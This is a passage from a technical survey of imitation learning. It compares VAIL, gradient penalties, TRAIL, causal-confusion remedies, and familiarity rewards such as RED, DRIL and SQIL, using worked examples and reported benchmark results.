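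Accuracy can also stay well below Fano's maximum. Suppose the code is a single number with variance 1, and its mean is 1 for all expert inputs and −1 for all agent inputs. The KL is 0.5, but the best discriminator is right only 84% of the time. This code contains about 0.34 nats of information, and the other 0.16 nats come from using r(z) in place of p(z). When Peng and colleagues trained a humanoid to dance with I_c = 0.5, the discriminator's accuracy settled at about 80%, whereas GAIL's discriminator soon became almost perfect, even with noise added to its inputs.

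### The imitation version: VAIL

Variational adversarial imitation learning (VAIL) adds this bottleneck to GAIL. Its discriminator judges states without actions, so it can learn from motion-capture clips. The agent's reward is

r(s) = −log(1 − D(μ(s)))

The reward is computed from the code's mean μ(s), so random variation in the code does not add noise to it. In the example above, a typical agent state has D = 0.12 and receives a reward of 0.13, while a typical expert state has D = 0.88 and receives 2.13. A state whose mean is halfway between them receives 0.69. The agent can therefore increase its reward by becoming partly similar to the expert, whereas an almost perfect discriminator might keep the reward near zero until the agent matched the expert closely.

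Peng and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the coefficients that determine a generator's gradient, so these coefficients can no longer become arbitrarily small when real and generated images are far apart. The proof assumes that every input satisfies the KL limit, but training enforces the limit only on average. The theorem also concerns gradients passed back to a generator, which VAIL's policy doesn't use, so the evidence for VAIL is mainly experimental.

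### Learning acrobatics from one clip

Peng and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with 34 degrees of freedom on five motion-capture clips, one at a time. Each clip supplied about 100 states. The behaviour cloning policies instead learned from 10,000 state-action pairs from agents trained on the hand-made reward. The table gives the average joint error in radians over three runs.

| Method | Backflip | Cartwheel | Dance | Run | Spin kick |
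|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 3.01 | 2.88 | 2.93 | 2.63 | 2.88 |
| GAIL | 0.74 | 0.84 | 1.31 | 0.17 | 1.07 |
| GAIL, input noise | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| GAIL, gradient penalty | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| VAIL | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| VAIL, gradient penalty | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Hand-made reward | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

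VAIL at least halved GAIL's error on the four harder skills, but made less difference to running, where GAIL was already accurate. Input noise improved the backflip but made the cartwheel and the run slightly worse, possibly because each motion needs a different amount of noise. Combining VAIL with a gradient penalty gave the lowest error of any adversarial method on every skill except the backflip, where results varied too much between runs to tell whether VAIL was better with or without the penalty.

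These averages reflect falls as well as how closely the humanoid followed the motion. If its torso touched the ground, the episode ended and the remaining time counted as an error of π radians. An agent that followed the backflip as accurately as the one trained with the hand-made reward, but lost one sixth of its time to falls, would have an average error of about 0.74, the same as GAIL. Part of VAIL's improvement may therefore come from falling less often.

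The discriminator's design also mattered. In both GAIL and VAIL, its weights changed with the *phase*, a number between 0 and 1 that marks progress through the clip. An ordinary network did well on running but much worse on complex skills such as the backflip and the dance, even with the bottleneck. An earlier adversarial method with a simpler discriminator had a backflip error of 1.33, which means that much of the total improvement on that skill came before the bottleneck was added. The phase suits clips with fixed timing and has no equivalent in a game of Breakout.

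### Learning to run from video

The bottleneck made a clearer difference when the demonstration was a video. VAIL learned to run by imitating a single clip, which GAIL failed to do. A reward based on the average pixel difference between the agent's image and the matching video frame also failed.

Peng and colleagues mapped which pixels most affected each discriminator's output. VAIL's discriminator responded to connected regions around the character, whereas GAIL's response was less structured and its gradients were usually much smaller. This fits the explanation that the output of GAIL's discriminator had become too flat to guide learning.

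The video task was easier than the motion-capture tasks in some respects. It used a two-dimensional character with 12 degrees of freedom, and the demonstration was a rendering of a simulated motion rather than footage of a person. Because the character differs from the humanoid in the motion-capture tests, GAIL's failure on video cannot be attributed to the images alone.

### Fixed and adaptive penalties

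With a very small fixed β, VAIL performed like GAIL. A large β sped up early learning but led to worse final performance. Adjusting β to maintain I_c = 0.5 gave the best results overall.

One likely reason is that the right penalty changes during training. At first, the agent and expert are easy to tell apart, so the discriminator needs a strong penalty. Later, the remaining differences are subtle, and the same penalty may remove the information needed to detect them. Adapting β reduces this problem, but someone still has to choose I_c.

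### Transferring a reward between mazes

Peng and colleagues also added the bottleneck to AIRL, producing VAIRL. AIRL's reward contains two learned functions, g and h, and VAIRL gives each its own encoder. They tested whether a reward learned in one maze could train a new agent in its mirror image. The C-maze has one internal wall and the S-maze has two. The table gives the average return over five runs in the mirrored mazes, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

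| Method | C-maze | S-maze |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL | −15.3 ± 7.8 | −0.2 ± 0.1 |
| AIRL, gradient penalty | −9.1 ± 0.4 | −0.1 ± 0.3 |
| VAIRL, no constraint (β = 0) | −25.5 ± 7.2 | 62.3 ± 33.2 |
| VAIRL | −10.0 ± 2.2 | 74.0 ± 38.7 |
| VAIRL, gradient penalty | −9.2 ± 0.4 | 156.5 ± 5.6 |
| Expert | −5.1 | 153.2 |

In the C-maze, a gradient penalty improved AIRL about as much as the bottleneck did. In the S-maze, AIRL failed with or without the penalty, while VAIRL with the penalty matched the expert.

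The versions with β = 0 keep the random encoder but remove the limit on information, and this clearly hurt performance in the C-maze. In the S-maze, the difference between 62.3 and 74.0 is small compared with the variation between runs, so most of VAIRL's advantage over AIRL there may come from the encoder's design or its noise. Because the agent observes only its two coordinates and the demonstrations included several hundred trajectories, the experiment tests whether a reward transfers, but not whether the method works with images or scarce data.

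### Gradient penalties

A gradient penalty limits how sharply the discriminator's output changes when its input changes. Blondé and colleagues add this term to the discriminator's loss:

λ · E[(‖∇D(s, a)‖ − k)²]

The term pushes the slope of D towards a target k, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Peng and colleagues set k = 0 and apply the penalty only to expert data. *Spectral normalisation*, which has a similar purpose, rescales the weights of each layer so that the layer cannot enlarge the distance between two inputs.

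Unlike the information constraint, a slope limit on raw images depends on how many pixels change. If the slope of D never exceeds 0.1, moving the ball in the earlier example can change D by at most 0.28, while the missing row of bricks can change it by up to 1. The limit therefore lets D change more in response to large visual differences than to small ones, even when a small one matters more to the task.

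Limiting the reward's slope can also make the value estimate more reliable. Blondé and colleagues show that without this limit, differences in the estimated value of similar states and actions can compound over time. In their setting, adversarial imitation that reuses old experience learned nothing without it. They list the information bottleneck among earlier remedies for overfitting but focus on simpler techniques, of which the gradient penalty offered the best trade-off.

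Orsini and colleagues found that spectral normalisation was the best overall of the seven regularisation techniques they tested, but gradient penalties, dropout and weight decay (which keeps network weights small) were only slightly worse. Without explicit regularisation, the discriminator did best with a learning rate at least 100 times lower than the policy's, so slow training may itself restrain it. They did not test the information bottleneck.

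Training can also fail because gradients become too large. *Exploring Gradient Explosion in Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) found that more than 36% of GAIL runs with deterministic policies diverged, even with a million expert data points. GAIL with randomised policies always converged but took about ten times as long. Limiting the size of the reward made training with deterministic policies more stable. Peng and colleagues argue that the bottleneck prevents vanishing gradients while a gradient penalty prevents exploding ones, which may explain why combining them often worked best.

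### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent results do not show that any one way of restraining the discriminator works best everywhere. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, tested GAIL on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, with ten demonstrations per game. In the table, a score of 0 matches random play and 1 matches the expert.

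| Technique | Asterix | Breakout | Space Invaders | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.18 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Weight decay | 1.44 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

The gradient penalty helped on Breakout and Space Invaders but more than halved the score on Asterix. Spectral normalisation had the lowest average score, although it was the best technique in Orsini and colleagues' robot tasks. Chirra and colleagues took their settings from that work, so tuning for MinAtar might change the ranking. Episodes also varied in length, and GAIL's positive reward favours survival, so the scores do not measure imitation alone.

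They also searched for a better way to convert the discriminator's output into a reward. GAIL's formula gives a state with D = 0.5 about five times the reward of one with D = 0.12, a value they associate with almost random play, while their formula gives it more than 100 times the reward. With a gradient penalty, the new formula raised the average score from 0.73 to 0.85, but without regularisation it lowered the score from 0.85 to 0.80. A discriminator's usefulness therefore depends on both its accuracy and the reward formula.

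Robotics researchers still use slope limits. *AMP* (2021), which trains simulated characters to imitate motion clips, reports that the gradient penalty was its most vital component in an ablation. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) reports that spectral normalisation seemed to make training more stable, but does not test this rigorously.

Adversarial rewards still perform worse than hand-made ones on some motion tasks. *LocoMuJoCo* (2026) compared GAIL with a hand-made reward for following motion-capture data on a simulated Unitree H1 humanoid, using 12 clips and five runs per clip. GAIL's median joint-position error was about 1.8 times as high.

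Neither Orsini and colleagues nor Chirra and colleagues tested an information constraint, so Peng and colleagues' experiments remain the main direct comparison with gradient penalties. In those experiments, VAIL did better on four of the five motions, with three runs per method.

### The constraint does not choose which information passes

The bottleneck limits how much information about the input reaches the discriminator, but not which information. Suppose that a border colour always identifies the expert's recordings, that the position of the paddle relative to the ball identifies them 70% of the time, and that each feature has two equally common values. With a limit of 0.2 nats, a noisy code for the border colour gives an accuracy of about 80%, while a code for the paddle's position that uses the same amount of information gives about 62%. The discriminator's loss therefore favours the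 border colour, although it is a *spurious feature*, one that separates the data but has no bearing on the task.

Tightening the limit would not solve this problem, because a weak discriminator can also rely on the wrong feature. A discriminator needs only about 0.02 nats of information to reach 60% accuracy. The discriminator in *KlaskTron-IL* was similarly weak and failed to produce good play, and it may have distinguished the expert's data by the size of the actions alone.

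The discriminator can also lack information it needs, and limiting its input cannot supply what is missing. When *AMP* left velocities out of the input, its character sometimes held a fixed pose on the ground instead of rolling.

Some recent methods apply a bottleneck elsewhere. *Rethinking Latent Redundancy in Behavior Cloning* (2025) applies it to a cloned robot policy, by minimising

β·I(x, z) + (predicted action − expert's action)²

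This objective favours information that predicts the expert's action, unlike VAIL's, which favours information that identifies the expert's data. A border colour that never changes within the demonstrations would not help predict an action, so the objective would not favour encoding it. The policy could still encode a feature that happens to accompany the right action. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) instead limits the information available to the demonstrator, to help a policy cloned from the recordings generalise better.

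## Discriminators that rely on irrelevant features

*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) argues that discriminators rely more on spurious features as the agent improves, which makes the reward less useful. Its proposed method, TRAIL, trains the discriminator to ignore these features by using data that contain no information about the task.

### How progress weakens the reward

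Suppose a robot arm has to lift a block, and the lighting changed slightly after the demonstrations. As a result, 90% of the expert's frames are dark, compared with 10% of the agent's. The block is in the air in 50% of the expert's frames. If lighting and lifting are independent, the best possible discriminator gives the agent these GAIL rewards for a bright frame:

| Share of agent's frames with block lifted | Reward, block lifted | Reward, block on table |
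|---|---|---|
| 5% (early in training) | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| 45% (later) | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Early in training, lifting the block multiplies the reward by about 13. Later, lifting it makes almost no difference, while a dark frame with the block still on the table gets a reward of 2.22. The gap in reward between lifting and not lifting would shrink anyway as the agent came to resemble the expert, but the lighting makes the later gap about five times smaller than it would otherwise be.

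The agent cannot change the lighting, so it learns nothing from this part of the reward. A GAN's generator, by contrast, controls every pixel and could correct the brightness. Żołna and colleagues therefore suggest that spurious features may be a more serious problem in control than in image generation.

### Why general regularisation may not help

A discriminator that relies on lighting, unlike one that has memorised particular images, would correctly classify new demonstrations recorded under the same lighting. Testing it on held-out demonstrations would therefore not reveal the problem, and collecting more demonstrations under that lighting would not fix it.

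Like the information constraint, strong regularisation can even make the problem worse, because "dark frames come from the expert" is a simpler rule than one about a block's position.

A discriminator can also overfit to spurious features. If there are irrelevant blocks on the table, it can memorise their positions in each demonstration. More varied demonstrations would help, but regularisation is still poorly suited to the problem because the discriminator has to locate blocks to reward lifting the right one. When Żołna and colleagues added spectral normalisation to GAIL, performance improved slightly, but the agent still failed when there were extra blocks.

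### How TRAIL works

TRAIL adds two *constraining sets*, one of expert frames and one of agent frames, chosen to differ only in spurious features. The simplest choice is the first few frames of every episode, before the arm has made progress on the task. Another is to record random behaviour in both the expert's and the agent's settings.

The discriminator should not be able to separate these two sets. At each update, it maximises

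G(s_E, s_A) − 1[accuracy ≥ ½] · G(ŝ_E, ŝ_A)

where G(s_E, s_A) = Σ log D(s_E) + Σ log(1 − D(s_A)) is the usual GAIL objective. Here s_E and s_A are ordinary expert and agent frames, and ŝ_E and ŝ_A come from the constraining sets. The indicator 1[…] equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Accuracy is the average of two proportions: expert frames with D of at least 0.5, and agent frames with D below 0.5.

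Consider a batch with two early frames from each source:

1. The discriminator outputs 0.9 and 0.7 for the expert's frames and 0.2 and 0.6 for the agent's. It classifies three of the four correctly, so its accuracy is 0.75 and the constraint applies.
2. The reversed term contributes 1.60 to the objective. Outputs of 0.5 for all four frames would contribute 2.77, so training pushes the discriminator to forget whatever distinguished them.
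3. Suppose the outputs later become 0.55 and 0.45 for the expert's frames and 0.50 and 0.52 for the agent's. Only one is now correct. Accuracy is 0.25, and the reversed term switches off.

Without the accuracy condition, the discriminator could increase the objective indefinitely by labelling early expert frames as the agent's with ever greater confidence.

TRAIL also stops an agent's episode early and restarts when the discriminator's output has exceeded the episode's median so far for ten consecutive steps. This keeps successful behaviour rare in the agent's data, so the discriminator can continue to associate success with the expert. In the lighting example, it would keep the share of lifted frames closer to 5% than to 45%. Stopping at a fixed step can also work well, but on a stacking task the results depended heavily on which step the researchers chose.

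### Lifting a block among distractors

Żołna and colleagues tested TRAIL on two simulated robot arms, with 100 human demonstrations per task. The agents received camera images of 64 × 64 pixels and readings from the arm's sensors. An agent scored 1 point for each step on which the task was complete, up to 200. These scores measured performance, but the TRAIL and GAIL agents did not train on them.

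On four tasks without deliberately added spurious features, TRAIL matched the human demonstrators. Behaviour cloning partly solved the lifting task and none of the others. An agent trained on the true reward, with the demonstrations in its memory, solved only lifting, which suggests that the discriminator's more frequent rewards helped TRAIL explore.

The clearest test of spurious features added two irrelevant blocks to the lifting task. The table shows the best average reward within 12 hours of training. Both methods stop episodes early, so they differ only in the constraining sets. Data augmentation here means randomly changing the images' brightness, contrast and saturation, cropping and rotating them, adding noise, and sometimes dropping a camera or another input.

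| Task | Method | With augmentation | Without augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting | GAIL with early stopping | about 165 | about 115 |
| Lifting | TRAIL | about 155 | about 165 |
| Lifting with distractors | GAIL with early stopping | about 30 | about 5 |
| Lifting with distractors | TRAIL | about 180 | about 10 |

With augmentation, the constraining sets made no clear difference to plain lifting but a large difference to lifting with distractors. Without augmentation, TRAIL also failed on the task with distractors. This may be because the constraint covers only early frames, so a discriminator that can memorise exact images may learn to ignore the distractors at the start of an episode and still use them later.

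A further test supports the explanation that GAIL's discriminator memorised the block positions. The agent's training episodes started with block positions taken from the demonstrations, so the discriminator could no longer use them to tell the agent from the expert. GAIL with early stopping then did much better, even though the evaluation still used new positions.

The other test used 25 held-out demonstrations. GAIL's discriminator gave outputs close to 1 for the demonstrations it had trained on but below 0.5 for the new ones, which is ordinary overfitting. TRAIL's discriminator gave similar outputs for both. The distractor task therefore shows that TRAIL helps when the discriminator memorises details of the scene. A separate experiment tested a systematic difference by changing the colour of the gripper between the demonstrations and the agent's training. GAIL with early stopping got worse,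 while TRAIL outperformed the demonstrators.

The agents also had the demonstrations in memory, which could help them learn even if the discriminator was useless. To measure this effect, Żołna and colleagues trained agents with a fixed reward of 1 for every expert frame and 0 for every agent frame. These agents achieved about half of TRAIL's score on plain lifting but less than 5 with distractors. Having demonstrations in memory may therefore explain much of the success on plain lifting, but it cannot explain TRAIL's score of 180 with distractors.

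### What the designer has to know

TRAIL does not require a list of spurious features, but the designer has to identify some data that contain no task information. For these robot tasks, using 1 to 20 early frames per episode worked well, and performance gradually declined with more. Random behaviour worked about as well as early frames on a task with both distractors and a different gripper colour.

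Choosing frames to train the discriminator to ignore irrelevant features is harder in Breakout. Every game starts with a complete wall, so early frames look much the same whoever is playing. Training on them cannot make the discriminator ignore the pattern of missing bricks, which appears only later. Frames from random play would show some missing bricks, but never the patterns that skilled play produces.

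Data augmentation also relies on prior knowledge, because each transformation assumes that some property of the image is irrelevant. Randomising colour, for example, would be a mistake if the robot had to choose a block by its colour. It also matters which network trains on the altered images. *Visually Robust Adversarial Imitation Learning from Videos with Contrastive Learning* (Giammarino, Queeney and Paschalidis, 2024) studies agents that learn from videos whose lighting or backgrounds differ from those in the agent's own environment. The method uses augmentation to train an image encoder, then passes the encoder's features to the discriminator. Augmenting the discriminator's training data as well lowered performance. Żołna and colleagues' discriminator learned its own features from images, which may explain why it needed augmentation directly.

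Ramazzina, Giammarino and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, avoid choosing augmentations by replacing each image with a map of changes in brightness. A pixel becomes +1 or −1 if the logarithm of its brightness has risen or fallen by at least a threshold C since the previous frame, and 0 otherwise. If the lighting doubles every pixel's brightness in both frames, the logarithms rise equally and the map stays the same. To keep stationary objects partly visible, the method shifts one frame by a pixel before comparing them. The method assumes that motion and edges matter and that static appearance does not, so it would also be unsuitable for choosing a block by its colour.

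### Looking for features that are reliable everywhere

Another approach is to compare data from several settings and favour features that predict the expert equally well in all of them. Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, add a penalty to the discriminator's loss L_e in each setting e:

L_e + λ · ‖∇_w L_e(w · Φ)‖², evaluated at w = 1

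Φ is the discriminator's output before it is converted to a probability, and w multiplies that output. If changing w slightly would reduce the loss in one setting, the output is too confident or too cautious there, and the penalty is positive.

For example, suppose the discriminator can identify the source of a frame from either the lighting or the position of the block. Lighting indicates the correct source 90% of the time with one group of demonstrators and 60% with another, while block position is correct 75% of the time with both. If the groups are the same size, each feature is correct 75% of the time overall, so ordinary training does not favour either. For both features, the best output for the combined data is log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 in favour of the source that the feature indicates. For lighting, the gradient is 1.10 × (0.75 − 0.90) = −0.16 in the first group and +0.16 in the second,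 so both incur a penalty. For block position, both gradients are zero, so neither group incurs a penalty.

This method needs data from different settings, such as several experts or the agent's earlier policies, rather than frames without task information. It assumes that whatever varies between settings is irrelevant, so it could discard a useful technique that only one expert knows. It also cannot detect a spurious feature that is equally reliable in every setting, such as a gripper colour shared by all the demonstrations.

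The evidence is mixed. In a two-dimensional navigation task with ten demonstrations, Ovinnikov and Buhmann report a consistent benefit, but the penalty improved the average return in only 16 of their 32 comparisons with unregularised GAIL and AIRL. The results were better on four simulated robots, where the penalty gave a higher average than both no regularisation and a gradient penalty in 15 of 16 comparisons. GAIL's score on the ant rose from 2,163 to 4,291. These experiments used physical measurements instead of images and did not add a known spurious feature, so the penalty may have helped simply by restraining the discriminator. On Hopper, even unregularised GAIL scored around 3,000 from demonstrations that averaged 1,710, so its score does not measure imitation alone.

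In a follow-up, *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) tested whether the learned rewards transfer to changed environments. In a grid world, three groups of experts took different routes to the same goal, and one route was much more common in the data. Ordinary maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning overfitted to these demonstrations, while the penalised version learned a reward that accounted for all the routes. The researchers also trained new policies on simulated robots with altered body masses. The penalty helped on three of the five robots over a wide range of mass changes and did no harm on the other two, but the researchers chose its strength separately for each robot.

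### Causal confusion in cloned policies

Behaviour cloning has no discriminator, but a cloned policy can also rely on the wrong feature. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly in the demonstrations, so the policy may learn to brake only when the light is on. When the policy drives, the light stays off until the policy brakes, so it may never brake.

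A policy can fail in this way and still be accurate on demonstrations. Suppose a driver brakes for 20 consecutive steps in a 400-step recording. A policy that copies the previous action is wrong only when braking starts and when it ends, so it is 99.5% accurate. When the policy drives, it copies its own previous action, so if it starts without braking, it never brakes.

To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the input in Mountain Car, Hopper and three Atari games. In the Atari games, the action appeared as a small symbol on the screen. Policies trained with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to do as well as those trained without it, or failed completely. On Pong, the extra information reduced the error on held-out demonstrations but lowered the score in play.

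The same pattern appears without an artificial symbol in driving experiments by Dequan Wang, Coline Devin and colleagues (2019), which de Haan and colleagues cite. In the game Grand Theft Auto V, a policy that also received the car's past positions predicted held-out actions better than one without them, but had about twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38).

De Haan and colleagues' remedy has three steps:

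1. Compress images into 30 or 50 variables that ideally each describe a separate aspect of the scene.
2. Train one policy network with random subsets of these variables hidden, so that it can act on any subset.
3. Run the policy with different subsets and estimate how much each variable helps, using either the total true reward or the expert's answers about selected states.

Thirty variables have more than a billion subsets, but the method estimates only one weight per variable. On Mountain Car and Hopper, it recovered most of the lost performance within tens of episodes. On Pong, it kept the variables for the ball and paddles and ignored the symbol. However, it needs more than demonstrations, and on the Atari games it worked only when it used the true reward.

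GAIL avoided the same confusion on Hopper, where adding the previous action did not significantly change its learning curve. This makes sense because an agent that copies its last action soon reaches states that the expert avoids, and the discriminator can penalise those states. Lighting is different because no action can change it. However, GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes on Hopper and did no better than chance on the Atari games.

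### Recent work on robot policies

*What Matters, When?* (2026) still describes image-based imitation policies as vulnerable to spurious correlations and visual distractors. But newer policies do not always fail by copying past actions. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured how well each action could be predicted from the previous one. The actions of older regression policies were more predictable than the expert's, as the copying explanation suggests. Those of diffusion policies were much less predictable than the expert's, so these policies used their past actions too little. Training them to predict past actions as well as future ones corrected this and improved success by more than 60% on average across six simulated tasks.

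*BPP* (Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) traces spurious correlations in policies with memory to gaps in the histories that the demonstrations cover. In one task, a robot had to enter a fixed seven-digit password, so it needed to remember how many buttons it had pressed. Training the policy's image encoder to predict this number made it more accurate on held-out demonstrations. But when the robot acted for itself, its accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and its success rate from 56% to 19%. Training on the correct target could not make up for the histories missing from the data. Predicting 50 actions at a time instead of 10 reduced the problem, which may be another reason why action chunking helps.

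One proposed method uses a pretrained vision-language model to identify a few important moments, such as each button press, and replaces the full history with them. As a result, a robot that misses a button twice before pressing it has the same remembered history as one that succeeds immediately. On four real-robot tasks, the method's success rate was 70% higher than that of the best alternative. Someone still has to specify which events matter in each task.

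Several methods identify the relevant features in other ways. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people look, and *AutoFocus-IL* (2025) uses a vision-language model to mark the important parts of an image. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) assumes that the designer already knows which variables affect which others, and under that assumption offers exact guarantees against confounding. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) instead learns which image features to use. Its encoder produces 153,600 features, too many to test every subset.

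Discriminators can also still find easy shortcuts, such as a difference in action size. In *KlaskTron-IL*, the expert never moved faster than 0.2 metres per second, while the GAIL agent moved at its limit of 1.0 on 99.65% of steps.

*TAD* shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of removing such a shortcut. With states and actions as input, its discriminator was about 99.8% accurate, but the robot policy succeeded in only 25.4% of attempts, down from 26.2% before training. Restricting the input to eight joint positions, along with several other changes, left success at 26.2%. Success reached 68.8% only in a later run with the same discriminator design but a much higher policy learning rate.

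## Rewarding the agent for staying near the demonstrations

GAIL's discriminator compares the expert's data with the agent's data, which changes at every update. Several methods avoid this changing comparison by giving the agent a simple reward for staying close to the demonstrations. Curiosity methods do the opposite and reward the agent for unfamiliar transitions.

### Three simple rewards

Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2019), in *Random Expert Distillation* (RED), measure familiarity with two networks. The target network has random weights that never change. The predictor network learns to reproduce the target's output, but only on the expert's state-action pairs. Its squared error L(s, a) tends to be small near those pairs and larger elsewhere. The reward is

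r(s, a) = exp(−σ·L(s, a))

with σ chosen so that most demonstrated pairs earn close to 1. The reward is fixed before the agent starts to practise.

In *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning* (DRIL), Brantley, Sun and Henaff (2020) train five policies by behaviour cloning, each on a different random resample of the demonstrations. The policies tend to agree where they have data and disagree where they have none. When the agent takes an action, DRIL computes the variance of the probabilities that the five policies give that action. The reward is +1 if this variance is at most the 98th percentile of the variances on the demonstrations, and −1 otherwise. Training alternates between reinforcement learning on this reward and behaviour cloning.

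*SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) trains the agent from a memory that holds both the demonstrations and the agent's own play. It assigns a reward of 1 to every demonstrated step and 0 to every step of the agent's own, without measuring familiarity. Each training batch contains equal numbers of the two kinds of step.

### The rewards for three Breakout screens

Suppose the agent moves left on three screens. The first appears in the demonstrations with the same move. On the second, the ball is a few pixels lower than on the first. The third comes from late in a game, when most of the bricks are gone, and no demonstration shows anything like it. The errors and probabilities below are invented, and we set σ = 1 and q = 0.01.

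| | Demonstrated | Nearby | Distant |
|---|---|---|---|
| RED: prediction error | 0.02 | 0.30 | 4.00 |
| RED: reward | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| DRIL: probabilities of "left" | 0.94, 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.70, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60, 0.70, 0.90 |
| DRIL: variance | 0.0002 | 0.0074 | 0.0816 |
| DRIL: reward | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| SQIL: reward in the demonstration | 1 | none recorded | none recorded |
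| SQIL: reward in the agent's own play | 0 | 0 | 0 |

SQIL gives the nearby and distant screens the same reward, but it can learn a higher value for the nearby one. It uses Q-learning, which estimates the long-term value of each action from its reward and the value of the next state. If the demonstrated screen has a value of 10 and the discount factor is 0.99, the nearby screen, one step away, has a value of 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, ignoring the bonus for varied actions. A screen 50 steps away has a value of 6.1. The agent therefore learns to return to the demonstrations, provided it has found a way back during its own play.

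As the agent improves, its memory fills with expert-like steps that have a reward of 0, which lowers the average reward for those steps. If a step is equally common in both halves of the batch, its average reward is 0.5. Reddy and colleagues found that this decline did no harm if they stopped training once the loss reached its minimum.

### Familiar behaviour can still be bad

An agent can stay close to the demonstrations without making progress. In an example from Brantley and colleagues, the agent starts in state 1 of a row of states and earns the true reward only in state 3. In state 2, the expert moves on 90% of the time and turns back the other 10%. A policy that always turns back goes between states 1 and 2 forever. Every move it makes appears in the demonstrations, so it scores about as well under RED or DRIL's disagreement reward as a policy that usually moves on.

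The same could happen in Breakout if the expert waits for a few frames before launching the ball. Waiting on the opening screen is then a demonstrated state-action pair, so RED gives the agent a reward of almost 1 per step for as long as it waits. DRIL's cloning loss discourages this, because a policy that always waits assigns a low probability to the expert's launch.

RED also has trouble when the expert acts randomly. If the expert takes every action in every state at least occasionally, then with enough data the demonstrations cover every state-action pair, and the reward is the same everywhere. Wang and colleagues reply that behaviour cloning should be sufficient with that much data.

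### Results from physical measurements

Wang and colleagues tested RED on five simulated robots, with four demonstrations each, but did not test it on images. RED scored 3,626 on Hopper, about the same as GAIL's 3,614, and 3,072 on HalfCheetah, well below GAIL's 4,516. On Walker2d, RED averaged 4,481 with a standard deviation of 21, while GAIL averaged 4,878 with a standard deviation of 2,848. A fixed reward may therefore make results more consistent even when it does not raise the average.

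In a driving task with a single human demonstration, the agent received 24 measurements and had to avoid obstacles on a straight track. The score was the distance covered before a collision.

| Method | Average distance | Best of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 795 | 1,576 |
| Behaviour cloning | 1,033 | 1,956 |
| RED | 4,825 | 7,485 |
| Expert | 7,485 | 7,485 |

All the policies started from behaviour cloning. The RED agent also received a penalty when an episode ended far from the demonstrations, as happens in a crash, so the comparison with GAIL does not show the effect of the familiarity reward alone. Without that penalty, RED's reward is always positive and has the same survival bias as GAIL's.

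### Results from images

Brantley and colleagues tested DRIL on six Atari games with 1 to 20 demonstrations. It beat behaviour cloning in most cases and often matched the expert with only a few demonstrations. They could not get meaningful performance from GAIL on these games, even after searching over its settings. The table gives scores for three games with three demonstrations each.

| Method | Space Invaders | Breakout | BeamRider |
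|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 257.0 | 2.7 | 689.7 |
| DRIL | 555.7 | 286.7 | 2,033.4 |
| DRIL, unclipped variance | 421.8 | 70.9 | 1,265.5 |
| DRIL, no cloning loss | 102.1 | 78.3 | 538.4 |

Survival bias could explain part of DRIL's success. On Ms. Pac-Man, the average reward stayed between about 0.94 and 1 during training, so the agent received +1 on at least roughly 97% of steps. The experiments do not include an agent trained with a constant reward, which would measure this effect.

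The version with unclipped variance shows that survival bias is not the whole explanation. Its reward is the negative of the variance, so it is never positive and, if anything, encourages the agent to end the episode early. This version still scored higher than behaviour cloning on all three games. The disagreement therefore seems to contain useful information, although the clipped reward works much better.

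SQIL's clearest result from images is on a car-racing game with 20 demonstrations. Reddy and colleagues tested the agent with the car initially facing along the track, as in the demonstrations, and with the car turned 90 degrees, so that the agent had to find its own way back onto the road.

| Method | Normal start | Turned start |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −68 | −21 |
| Behaviour cloning | 698 | −45 |
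| GAIL | −66 | −97 |
| SQIL | 704 | 375 |
| Expert | 704 | 480 |

Behaviour cloning drove the car well enough from familiar starting positions, but tended to drive straight into the grass from an unfamiliar one. A similar test on Lunar Lander, which uses physical measurements, shows that SQIL's recovery depends on both practice data and information about later states. From an unfamiliar starting position, SQIL landed successfully 89% of the time, compared with 12% without practice data and 41% with a discount factor of 0, which removes the information about later states.

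With 20 demonstrations per game, SQIL also outscored both behaviour cloning and a version of GAIL corrected for survival bias on Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. The original, biased GAIL beat SQIL on Breakout and matched it on Space Invaders, which Reddy and colleagues attribute to the bias.

### Learning a value function directly: IQ-Learn

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, keep the aim of adversarial imitation but remove the contest between two networks. They train a single function, Q(s, a), which estimates the long-term value of each action, including a bonus for varied behaviour. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, this function determines the best policy:

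π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ_a′ exp Q(s, a′)

It also determines the reward that would make those values correct:

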